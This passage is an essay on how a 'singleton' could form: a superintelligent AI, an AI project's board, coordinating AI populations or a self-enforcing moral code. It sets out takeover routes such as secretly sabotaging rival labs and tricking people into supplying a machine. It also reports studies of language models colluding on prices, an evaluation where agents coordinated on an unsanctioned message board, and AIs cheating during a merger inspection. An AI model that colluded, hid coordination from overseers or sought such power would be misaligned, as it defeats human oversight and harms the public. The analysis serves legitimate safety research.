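- People plotting to seize power have to worry that one of them will talk, or will push the others aside afterwards. A single machine has nobody to recruit, and even copies of it might trust one another more than people do.
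- Conquest is expensive and bloody. A machine that was far enough ahead might win without much of a fight.

Uncertainty and cost probably mattered a lot in the American case. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, so its lead was probably not decisive in Bostrom's sense. The comparison may therefore show less about human restraint than it seems to.

The first two considerations depend on the machine's goals. Nobody has to build a machine that seeks unlimited resources, and developers try to train their systems to respect rules, though it is hard to know whether such training would hold when the whole world was at stake. The point about plotters seems stronger because it applies whatever the machine's goals are, and even if people remain in charge of it. A dictator normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse, but with an obedient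 superintelligence he would need hardly any of them.

### Fences, warnings and commands

A farmer governs cows without sharing a language with them. A stone wall keeps them in whether or not they understand what it is for. An electric fence is weaker, but cows learn to avoid it after a shock or two. Some dog collars beep before giving a shock, and the beep is a code with a single signal. These methods would not be enough to govern a tenant of the field, because the tenant has to know what the rent is, when it is due and who pays if the barn burns down.

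A machine could govern people in any of these ways. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. A threat works only if the person threatened knows what to do and expects to be left alone after doing it. A machine that ruled by threats would therefore have to make itself understood, at least through a code, while one that took what it wanted or physically prevented what it didn't want would not need to communicate.

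In this second way, a machine could exercise both of the powers that Bostrom ascribes to a singleton. It could guard its supremacy by disabling any chip factory it did not control. It could tax people by diverting a tenth of the electricity from every power station, and allocate a valley by letting some vehicles in and stopping the rest. The inhabitants would notice the results but, like the uploads in Bostrom's 1998 example, they would not need to share a language with the machine or even know that they had a ruler.

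The almost undetectable machine in Bostrom's 2005 note is the extreme case. If it secretly banned building a second superintelligence, laboratories that tried would see their largest experiments keep failing, and they might blame the hardware for years. Because a secret ban deters nobody, the machine would have to stop each new attempt itself. Announcing the ban would deter most laboratories and so take less effort, although a superintelligence might not care much about the extra work.

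The machine would probably have to understand the people it governs, because a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, and people plan revolts by talking to one another. This wouldn't require a common language in the usual sense, where both sides can speak and understand, because the machine could monitor people just by understanding them. That may be the easiest part for a machine. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, Bostrom said that today's AI systems already communicate in very natural language and understand human concepts. He cited this as one way AI has developed better than people might have feared.

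Physical control also has limits. A machine can recognise a bomb factory by what is in it, but a fraud may look like an honest sale until somebody compares the goods with what the seller promised. To prevent fraud, the machine would have to interpret contracts, and the parties would want to know how it read them. It would have to explain more of its decisions as it took on more of ordinary law. If the inhabitants are to decide what the machine does, as Bostrom's note allows, they would also have to tell it what they wanted, and a few fixed signals could not express much of that.

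A machine could more easily do without common institutions. It could apply and enforce its own rules without judges, tax collectors or police, so the people under it would not have to fill any roles or run anything together. They could keep their existing courts and parliaments, or have none.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether one machine could get that far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for a machine improving itself at explosive speed.

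Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve one another, keeps the best ones for itself, and plans to stay quiet until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart wrote in 1962 about using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But his funding ran out in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

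He also argued that the gap between a leader and its competitors shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they depend on one another for supplies. He believed that the winners at the origin of life left no trace of any other form, and that farming and industry had much less lopsided results mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions mattered, but added one he thought decisive for AI, how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress.

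Yudkowsky then distinguished three possible technological landscapes. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody can take everything, even if competitors share nothing. It might be steeper, so that a leader pulls away unless competitors share what they find. Or there might be cliffs, where one further discovery lets its owner take over the world, no matter how much everyone had shared before. He placed molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, in the steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs.

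He thought the choice at the top of a cliff was simple for a machine with no concern for people. In his example, the machine gets 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. These invented numbers illustrate what such a machine would prefer if it had the option. Hanson mainly doubted whether it would have the option.

Hanson also worried about the effects of this kind of talk, because people can treat any large new technology as a total war that only one side survives, and if enough of them do, the war becomes real. He thought that governments tend to exaggerate the advantage of being first and the danger of letting others lead. Announcing a plan to build a machine that would take over the world would look like a declaration of war, even if the machine was meant to be kind.

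In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky replied that he was describing the technology, not recommending a war. He added that a machine able to become a singleton might do so without killing anyone or telling anyone how to live. He abhorred a future without a singleton, in which countless powers would spend their resources on defence or on racing to seize more, and a sadist with enough computers could torture captive minds undetected. If machines improved too slowly for one to take over, he would favour a constitution for uploads that worked like a computer's operating system, with a majority vote controlling its master account. The voters would need a language to decide what to vote on, though a code would be enough for casting the votes.

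Several readers were less keen in the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*. One wrote that any government with absolute power terrified him, and that a tyrant would eventually take control of it. Another replied that Lord Acton's warning about power corrupting was about humans. Power may not corrupt the machine, but that doesn't answer the worry about whoever sets it up. A third reader pointed out that a singleton could later dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back a wave of colonisers that had spread across space.

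The two men also disagreed about trade. Hanson thought AIs would leave humans alone if both relied on the same property rights, because exterminating one group of owners would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would find it easy and very profitable to agree to exclude slow, defenceless humans from the system. Hanson denied that they could easily do this and still preserve the institutions. Yudkowsky's single machine would not need to share anything with people, including the institutions that Hanson's position requires AIs and people to share.

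By December, Hanson had concluded that their real disagreement was over locality, meaning whether one small project could grow much faster than everything around it. He separated a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the particular things it knows. If AI advances mainly through content, and developers share designs and information, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A single project would need many powerful insights about architecture, close together, to outgrow the rest. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times better, which Hanson thought was still nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky still thought a few deep insights could achieve much more, because human brains are slow and badly designed. They never settled this, though Hanson said that if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions,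 he might well join his coalition.

Events since 2008 support Hanson on some points. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and Google's competitors adopted it. The models improved largely by training on more text with more computing power. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if content mattered as much as he suspected. Those projects found it more useful to let machines learn from ordinary text. Nobody in 2008 was arguing about a world in which machines already did much of the programming, so the part of the debate about self-improvement remains open.

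Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, attacked Bostrom's version of the argument. Cegłowski compared it to the fear in 1945 that an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could rule that out because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. He also objected that people wrongly treat intelligence as a property of individual minds. If the world's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they could not make a microchip for centuries, because they would lack the mines, the factories and other people's skills.

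This is a good objection to the idea that being clever is enough to take over the world. It is weaker against a machine connected to the internet, which would not be on an island and could pay people to make things for it, or trick them into doing so. The machine would still depend on those people for a while, and during that time they could refuse to supply it if they realised what was going on.

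### How large the leads have been

AI developers' leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, but then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtook one another repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one capabilities index. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on it with 154 points, three more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Less than a year later, according to Bloggingheads.tv (2026), the journalist Robert Wright was discussing on his podcast why Google had fallen off the frontier. A podcast listing isn't a ranking, but this one suggests that Google's lead had not become decisive.

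Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how quickly knowledge spreads. In 2024 Epoch found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using its new index, it put the average delay at about three months. The two studies used different methods, which may partly explain the fall, and the later estimate is now a year old. Neither figure suggests that one project is starting to pull far ahead of the rest.

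Bostrom could accept all this and still defend his argument, because the same lead in months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose that two projects follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Real ability can't be measured this neatly, but a six-month lead that hardly matters now could become overwhelming if progress speeds up, even if the lead stays at six months.

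A follower might also be unable to keep up if the leader stopped selling access to its model, because some developers improve their own models by training them on its answers. A company that kept its best system for its own research, as UberTool planned to, would also look weaker on public tests than it was. However, a short burst of progress might end before the leader could use it to gain power over anything outside its own computers, and spies could copy a model within hours.

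Much therefore depends on whether AI systems that do AI research would start a self-sustaining feedback loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how much software improves each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If the software becomes more than twice as good, automated research can keep accelerating without extra chips. They thought the evidence from past research suggested this could happen. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from the same data on leading AI companies. Extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of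 the experiments that matter.

That leaves the central premise undecided. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated such an explosion would be, and that nobody can rule out an extreme degree of all three. This describes the evidence reasonably well, but being unable to rule out an extreme explosion is little reason to expect one.

Bostrom seems relieved by how AI has developed so far. He told Watson that people find it easier to take superintelligence seriously when AI improves every year. A sudden scientific discovery that quickly led to superintelligence would have left far less time to prepare. He was talking about the approach to human-level AI, and progress could still be fast after that point even if the approach is gradual.

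Bostrom has also continued to discuss the singleton in public. His July 2024 talk with Wright, whose book *Nonzero* is cited in Bostrom's 2005 note for the long growth of human organisation, included a segment that NonZero Newsletter headed "Should we welcome a 'singleton' overlord?" When the two met again in September 2026, according to Bloggingheads.tv, they discussed whether a singleton will emerge and whether to slow AI down. These questions are closely connected because the pace of AI progress affects how far ahead a leader can get. If everyone slowed down so that ability doubled every six months instead of every month, a half-year lead would make the leader twice as capable as the follower instead of 64 times as capable. If only the leader slowed down, the others would catch up, and one of them might then pull ahead.

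### When an AI project becomes a government

A machine could produce a singleton while doing what its developers want. Forethought's note on world government imagines that developers succeed in controlling the first AI with general human-level ability. They would have to give it a written set of principles, and someone would have to decide what it should do where these were unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI then quickly improved into a superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would have become the world's government, although it was set up to run a research project and no one had chosen it to govern.

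The note describes its conclusions as weakly held. A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its own government has an army, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. A government project would not face that obstacle, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they got a copy of the AI. Those threats would be less effective against an alliance of governments that included all the important chip suppliers. The project best able to become a singleton may therefore be one led by several governments, which would need some way of making decisions together.

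The AI's principles are a text, and the people who interpret it need to understand one another and the machine. They also need rules about who makes the final decision. People outside the project could be governed without sharing that language or those rules. So a machine singleton that people control seems to need a common language and an institution for the small group in charge, while a machine that controls itself needs neither.

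Forethought thinks a company's rules would be a poor constitution for such a group. They are not designed to restrain political power, and a chief executive with a superintelligence might outwit the board or ignore it. If the government stepped in then, it would have to design something better in a hurry. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by governments from the beginning, under a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, started this way. But Intelsat's members had roughly the same armies when they renegotiated as when they signed. In an AI project, whoever controlled the machine might no longer have to bargain, so the members would have to renegotiate before that happened, or the machine would have to enforce the renegotiation.

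The project would also struggle to make credible promises to the countries left outside it. Forethought recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly so that they are not tempted to steal the AI or bomb the place where it runs. Translating these promises into every language would not make them credible. A promise between states is usually credible because breaking it would harm the state that made it, but a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises with almost no harm to itself. To make them credible, it would have to give outsiders a way to stop it that they could still use, and then it would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

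## Many AI systems acting as one

A superintelligent AI that governed a planet would probably run in many data centres at once, as thousands of copies or specialised parts that exchange results. AI systems built by rival companies might also start working together so closely that they amounted to a single agency. Either group would count as a singleton only if it had the two powers and its behaviour was coordinated and directed at goals.

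### Standards and translators

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined uploaded minds that stop doing their own arithmetic because they can rent a specialised module that does it better, and then hand over their language and decisions for the same reason. Minds that kept doing everything themselves would fall behind. Modules that follow a common standard would be more productive because each could work with many others.

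Bostrom did not think everybody would have to adopt the same standard. Several might coexist, with translators between them. Standardisation might also be unworkable, because a mathematics module may only work well with one particular language module, and both may have to suit the module that makes the decisions. In that case, the most efficient unit would be a whole mind of roughly human scope. He saw no strong reason to be confident of this.

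A population of AI systems could get most of the benefit of a common language by sharing a few standard formats. If 100 modules each use their own format, every pair needs a translator, for a total of 4,950. With one common format, each module needs only one adapter, so 100 adapters are enough. With three formats, the modules need just three more translators, one for each pair of formats.

Today's language models have made this easier than Bostrom had reason to expect. They learn from much the same text, can all read English, and can often follow a new data format after reading a page of documentation. But Bostrom's doubt about standardisation still applies to sharing what is happening inside a neural network, because English is a slow way to convey it and the internal workings of two separately trained networks generally don't match.

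### How a code starts without an agreement

If words get their meanings by agreement, people seem to have needed words to reach the agreement. The philosopher David Lewis tried to solve this puzzle in *Convention* (1969), using a game in which two players develop a code without discussing it.

In one version, a sender can see whether the weather is wet or dry. A receiver can't, but has to choose between an umbrella and a sun hat. The sender can show a red or blue card, but neither colour means anything yet. Both players score a point if the receiver's choice suits the weather; otherwise neither does.

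The sender has four possible rules: red for wet and blue for dry, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 combinations. Only two of them succeed every time:

| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Convention A | red card, umbrella | blue card, sun hat |
| Convention B | blue card, umbrella | red card, sun hat |

Two other combinations always fail, because the players give the cards opposite meanings. The remaining twelve succeed half the time if wet and dry days are equally common, because either the sender shows the same card whatever the weather or the receiver ignores the card.

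The two perfect conventions are equally good, so the players need another way to choose. Lewis thought they would follow precedent or pick an option that stood out. In later models, they need only reinforce choices that succeed. Suppose the sender has one urn for wet days and one for dry days, and draws a red or blue ball from that day's urn to decide which card to show. The receiver has an urn for each card, with balls marked "umbrella" and "hat". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. After a success, each player puts the ball back and adds another like it.

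If the first day is wet and the players happen to draw red and "umbrella", their chance of success on the next wet day rises from 50% to about 61%. On a dry day it falls to about 42%, because a red card now makes the umbrella more likely. But on a dry day a blue card still works half the time and a red one only a third, so the dry-weather urn gradually gains more blue balls than red. One early success can therefore lead the players to convention A.

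Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that players who learn like this will reach one of the two perfect conventions with probability one. In simulations of harder versions, with three kinds of weather or far more wet days than dry ones, the players sometimes get stuck in a code that only partly works.

The game gives both players the same score, so the sender never has a reason to mislead. It shows how a code could start among AI systems whose goals are already compatible, but not how their goals would become compatible.

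### Naming conventions among language models

Agreeing on a common word is harder for a population than for a pair, because each agent meets others who may have settled on a different one. Researchers study this with the naming game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses the game's classical rules as its benchmark. Under these rules, a speaker offers a word to a listener. If the word is already on the listener's list, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. The number of interactions before everyone agrees grows as the population to the power of 3/2, so four times as many agents need eight times as many interactions, or twice as many each. Language models sometimes break these rules by rejecting a word already on their list, or by dropping all their other words for a new one.

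Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a game in random pairs. Each copy picked one of ten letters from a list whose order changed every time. The pair gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five interactions, but the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population. The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude. Every population came to agree on one letter, and three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

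The agents behaved much like the players with urns. When the researchers cut the choice to Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 repeated a letter 99.4% of the time after it worked and abandoned it 97.3% of the time after it failed. Populations of copies favoured M, even though copies with no memory of earlier rounds chose each letter about half the time. Testing one copy on its first move would therefore not have revealed the preference, which seems to come from how the copies reacted to a run of failures. After failing with Q and then with M, a copy picked Q 45% of the time. After failing with M and then with Q, it picked M 85% of the time.

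How well a convention survives an attack matters more for a singleton. Ashery and colleagues let a population of language models settle on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to change everyone's habit. Among the language models, the share required ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% was a single agent in a Llama 3 population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. Such a change would matter far more if the convention were a rule against attacking other systems instead of a choice of letter.

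Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might just be repeating experiments described in their training data. The three researchers answered, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), that they had deliberately chosen a well-known game to compare the models with people and with theory. This doesn't rule out the objection, but a model could hardly learn from the published experiments that M beats Q, even if it might learn to copy its partner.

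A newer test gives more support to the critics, though not quite for the reason they gave. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve small models that anyone can download, and conventions formed in ten. In six, the agents agreed as early as the scoring rule could detect, and in the five with full records, all of the first twenty interactions were matches. The agents had all picked the first name on a list that they saw in the same order.

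When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They still settled on the same name, so the copies seem to share a preference for particular names as well as for the top of a list. Copies of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before. The agents therefore do negotiate to some extent, but copies of one model start much closer to agreement than strangers would, an advantage that systems from different developers might lack.

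The conventions also depended on details that should not matter. With Microsoft's Phi-3, agents formed one in 90% of runs when their instructions described their character in a sentence, and in none when the same description came as a table. Bin Tareaf could estimate the size of minority needed to overturn a convention for seven of the twelve models. Two needed 20%, which is negligibly below the human range of 21% to 25% in a group of 24, and five needed 30% or more. All twelve models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the best current systems may well behave differently.

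These experiments also let any agent meet any other, while agents in real systems often deal with only a few neighbours. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places sixteen agents on eight differently shaped networks, each agent with three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies larger populations by replaying choices that researchers had already extracted from four models, because querying live models at every step would cost too much. Its title links network shape to both agreement and vulnerability. If this holds for real systems, a population's safety from a determined minority would depend partly on which agents interact.

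### High prices without a conspiracy

Agents in a naming game gain nothing by disagreeing, but two competing sellers can each win customers by undercutting the other. When sellers keep prices high anyway, without discussing them, economists call it tacit collusion. Each charges the high price as long as the other does, and goes back to competing if the other undercuts.

Suppose a seller earns 10 a week while both keep prices high, 16 in a week when it alone undercuts, and 6 a week once both compete. Undercutting gains it 6 this week but costs it 4 in every later week, because both then compete. If it values profit a week from now at a fraction *d* of the same profit today, the later losses add up to 4*d*/(1 − *d*). These losses outweigh the gain when *d* is above 0.6, so the sellers can keep prices high only if both are patient enough.

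Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to collude on prices after long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models do so quickly and without special training. They had two models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market and told each, in everyday language, to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding or retaliating, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The models could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. They soon reached prices well above the competitive level, as did GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

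To look for the cause, Fish and colleagues then rewound a simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war from another run. The model went on to set substantially higher prices. Prices were also higher when the instructions repeated the point about long-run profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could sell more. The sellers' restraint seems to depend partly on an expected threat that nobody had to state, as the theory suggests.

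This kind of cooperation breaks down easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers and measured how far their prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |
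| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient language model and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |

The pairing with the simpler program bears most directly on whether a common code is necessary. Keppo and colleagues concluded that the program could not interpret the prices the language model used to signal cooperation, so the two stayed close to competing. The five language models could interpret each other's prices but still failed to cooperate. A difference in size between models did little harm, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A shared code helps sellers cooperate, but it does not hold a larger group together. A singleton would also need a way to stop new rivals, and even a successful group of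 three cannot stop a fourth seller from opening.

AI agents can do more when they have an open channel for communicating with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a finding by Redwood Research and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated through their own unsanctioned message board. The agents were not a singleton, because they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could switch off, and they had no control over anything like taxes or territory.

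### Merging by bargain

Two AI systems might be able to cooperate in a way that people can't, by building a successor that replaces them both and has a mixture of their goals. The cryptographer Wei Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that such mergers could let AIs coordinate much more easily than humans do.

Suppose one machine's goal is to have as many telescopes as possible, another's is to have as many gardens as possible, and both claim the same mountain and valley. The mountain has room for 10 telescopes or 2 gardens, and the valley for 4 telescopes or 10 gardens. If the machines fight, each has an even chance of winning both sites, but the fighting ruins half of each site. On average, the telescope machine would get 3.5 telescopes and the garden machine 3 gardens.

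Instead, they could build a successor that maximises

telescopes + *w* × gardens

where *w* is the weight they agree to give to gardens. If *w* is 1, the successor puts 10 telescopes on the mountain and 10 gardens in the valley, and each machine gets about three times what it could expect from fighting. They would hardly have to haggle, because any weight between 0.4 and 5 leads to the same plan.

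They could reach this deal with very little communication. Each has to describe its goal, perhaps by sharing the program it uses to count telescopes or gardens, and they have to agree on one number, the weight. But suppose the telescope machine builds the successor and secretly sets the weight at 0.3. The successor would fill both sites with telescopes, giving the telescope machine 14 instead of 10 and the garden machine nothing. The garden machine should therefore expect cheating and refuse to merge, and both would lose a deal that was good for them even though they understood it perfectly.

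Inspection could make the deal work. Suppose the garden machine examines the successor before giving up control of anything, and fights if it finds a trick. If it detects cheating with probability *q*, the telescope machine can expect 14(1 − *q*) + 3.5*q* telescopes from cheating. Once *q* is above about 0.38, this is less than the 10 it would get by being honest. An inspector that caught four tricks in ten would therefore be good enough here, though it would have to catch more if the telescope machine stood to gain more from cheating or lose less from fighting.

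Real AI systems don't store their goals as a weight that an inspector could look up. Nobody can yet reliably work out what a neural network will pursue from the billions of numbers that make it up. A successor might also behave well only until the old machines had shut down. The two machines could build the successor together, watching each other at every step, and hand over their resources gradually. These precautions would work less well if one machine was clever enough to hide something that the other wouldn't recognise.

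A fixed weight also works less well for the machines if they disagree about facts, such as how often clouds will cover the mountain. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch showed that the best bargain would then generally shift weight over time towards whichever party's predictions had been more accurate. Both machines can accept these terms because each expects its own predictions to be right. The successor might end up mostly serving one of them, but by then the other would have no separate power to object.

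Before two machines merge, they need a way to describe their goals to each other and an agreed procedure for inspection. After the merger, the original machines no longer exist, so their successor needs neither the language nor the procedure to keep the peace between them. Creating a singleton may therefore require a language that the singleton can later do without. But the merger produces a singleton only if no other power remains outside it, or if the successor can overpower any that does.

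### One agent or many

On one view, it is a mistake to ask whether a population of AI systems is one agent or many, because the difference is a matter of degree. Communication is much denser within a human mind than between minds, but this is an accident of how brains evolved, and even a single mind doesn't coordinate its parts perfectly. Machines could communicate at any level in between. The EA Forum entry on singletons fits this view quite well, since it only requires humanity to behave "roughly" like a coherent agent.

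Some populations would probably have no natural boundaries between individuals, as this view holds. But the amount of communication is a poor guide to whether something acts as one. Trading firms send thousands of messages a second through a stock exchange and remain rivals. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In laboratory tests, one half of a patient's brain could then respond to a picture that the other half had not seen. Yet these patients mostly behaved like one person in everyday life, presumably in part because the two halves shared a body and could not move apart.

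The power to prevent threats similarly depends on whether members can resist joint decisions. Imagine a thousand copies of one model, each in sole control of a data centre. They might talk constantly, but if any of them could refuse a joint decision and defend itself, by Bostrom's definition there would be a thousand agencies at the highest level. If no copy could keep running without the consent of the rest, they could form a single agency even if they hardly talked. Being identical would help them predict one another, but it would also be dangerous, because an argument or hidden flaw that turned one copy against the arrangement might turn all of them at once, leaving no loyal copies to stop the revolt.

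Taxation is a harder test, since each member does better by keeping its own share while the others pay. Bin Tareaf included a game that resembles a tax. Four copies of a model each received 20 points a round for ten rounds and decided how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every player, so a player who contributed one point lost 0.6, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In some runs, players could also spend points to fine one another, which tends to raise contributions among people. The option to fine lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on fines.

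Another model, Qwen3-8B, contributed everything it had in both the first and last rounds and never fined anyone. A population of such models could raise taxes without a tax collector, but it might have no way to respond if a single member stopped paying.

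## A moral code that enforces itself

Unlike those copies of Qwen3-8B, people who follow a moral code could at least refuse to help a member who stopped paying. In the 2005 note, Bostrom imagines a code that spreads and holds together in this way, with no government or machine behind it. His argument takes one paragraph, and he hedges nearly every step:

- The code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat other people.
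- Enough agents accept the code.
- Monitoring and enforcing compliance is feasible enough.
- It might then pay everyone else to join, which could make the code universal.
- The code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society.

The first four steps could make a code universal, but only the last would make it a singleton. A code that only required followers to lend each other tools might spread to every country without affecting any arms race.

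Bostrom's 2014 version, global norms with provisions for their own enforcement, covers more cases than his 2005 version. The provisions could include inspectors and a court, so a treaty organisation might qualify, and the norms could have spread for reasons other than the benefits of joining. In the 2005 version, followers enforce the code through their ordinary dealings with one another, which makes it the better candidate for a singleton without common institutions.

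### How many followers are enough

Bostrom doesn't say how many agents are enough or how good the monitoring has to be. A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how the two are related. People meet in pairs. A follower who takes the other person for a follower does them a favour, which is worth *b* to the recipient and costs the giver *c*. Followers judge correctly with probability *q*. Following the code also costs each of them *k*, perhaps in profits they have to forgo. Other people do no favours but sometimes receive one by mistake. If a share *p* of the population follows the code, following it pays when

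*pb*(2*q* − 1) − *c*[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] − *k* > 0

The first term is the extra help a follower can expect. The second is the cost of the favours a follower does, including those done for the wrong people. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, the results are:

| How often followers judge correctly | Share of followers needed before following pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 33% |
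| 70% | 63% |
| 60% | following never pays |

Below about 64% accuracy, following the code wouldn't be worthwhile even if everybody else followed it. At 90% accuracy, a code followed by a tenth of the population would lose followers, while one followed by a quarter would gain them. A new code could pass the 19% threshold locally, because the threshold applies to the people each person deals with. A few hundred founders who traded mostly with one another would be well above it in their own town, even if nobody elsewhere had heard of them.

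This calculation doesn't depend on the code being good. A code that told its followers to persecute people with red hair could spread just as well. Two codes could also spread. If 60% of people follow one code and 40% a rival, then with the same numbers, followers of the larger code average 0.96 per meeting and followers of the smaller one 0.64. People who met at random and could switch freely would gradually move to the larger code. But if each group dealt mostly with its own members, no one would gain by switching, and the world would remain divided into two blocs instead of forming a singleton.

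The model depends heavily on whether followers of the moral code can recognise one another. A set of signals, like traffic lights, may be enough for this. A badge that means "I follow the rules" works between people who share no language, as long as only followers wear it.

### Badges and mimics

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson studied something like this badge in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. He started with a population stuck in a poor habit. The habit is evolutionarily stable, so a few people who behave differently do worse than the rest, even though everyone might do better if they all changed together. Robson then added mutants who carry a signal that puts them at no disadvantage and who look for it in others. They treat people without the signal as everybody else does, so they lose nothing, and they use the better habit among themselves, so they do better than the rest even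 while they are rare. The invented model gives the same result, since its threshold falls to zero if followers never misjudge anyone and *k* is zero.

Robson's simplest example was a coordination game, where nobody gains by pretending. If some merchants switch from the clumsy weights everyone uses to a better set, and wear a badge to show it, a merchant who wears the badge but keeps the old weights only spoils his own trades.

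Pretending does give a player an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. Robson found that when players meet only once, signallers can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently, because a mimic who wears the badge, accepts favours and returns none does better than any honest follower. When the game is repeated and players can respond to earlier moves, Robson's argument seemed to make cooperation inevitable in the end. That result is more encouraging for a village than for a world in which most people never meet twice.

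Mimics also greatly weaken the code in the invented model. If followers still recognise one another 90% of the time, but outsiders with copied badges pass as followers half the time, following the code is worthwhile only when at least about 88% of people already do. If outsiders pass more than about 53% of the time, following is never worthwhile, and people would abandon even a code that everyone had followed.

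The badge therefore has to be hard to copy, or show what a person has done instead of what he claims to be. Bostrom counts reliable lie detection among the technologies that might help a singleton form, and it would be very useful against mimics. Lie detection requires asking a question, but examiners could ask everyone the same one, such as "Have you cheated a follower this year?", which would need to be translated only once into each language.

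### Punishment by strangers

Cheating also becomes less attractive if people punish those who have cheated somebody else. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that cooperation can survive in communities where people keep changing partners, even if each person knows only their own experience.

Game theorists call the strategy behind this result contagion, as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*. Each person cooperates until someone cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. The cheating spreads and eventually hurts the person who started it. If all eight billion people on Earth met one random partner per round, cheating would take about 38 rounds to reach everyone. This threat deters anyone who cares enough about the future from cheating in the first place, even if people have no badges or names and cannot talk to each other.

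This depends on some strong assumptions, namely that people meet at random, are patient, and act rationally. In the simplest version, a single mistake would set off the same epidemic as deliberate cheating. The economist Glenn Ellison later found versions that recover from rare mistakes, but they don't help against people who always cheat, whatever the consequences.

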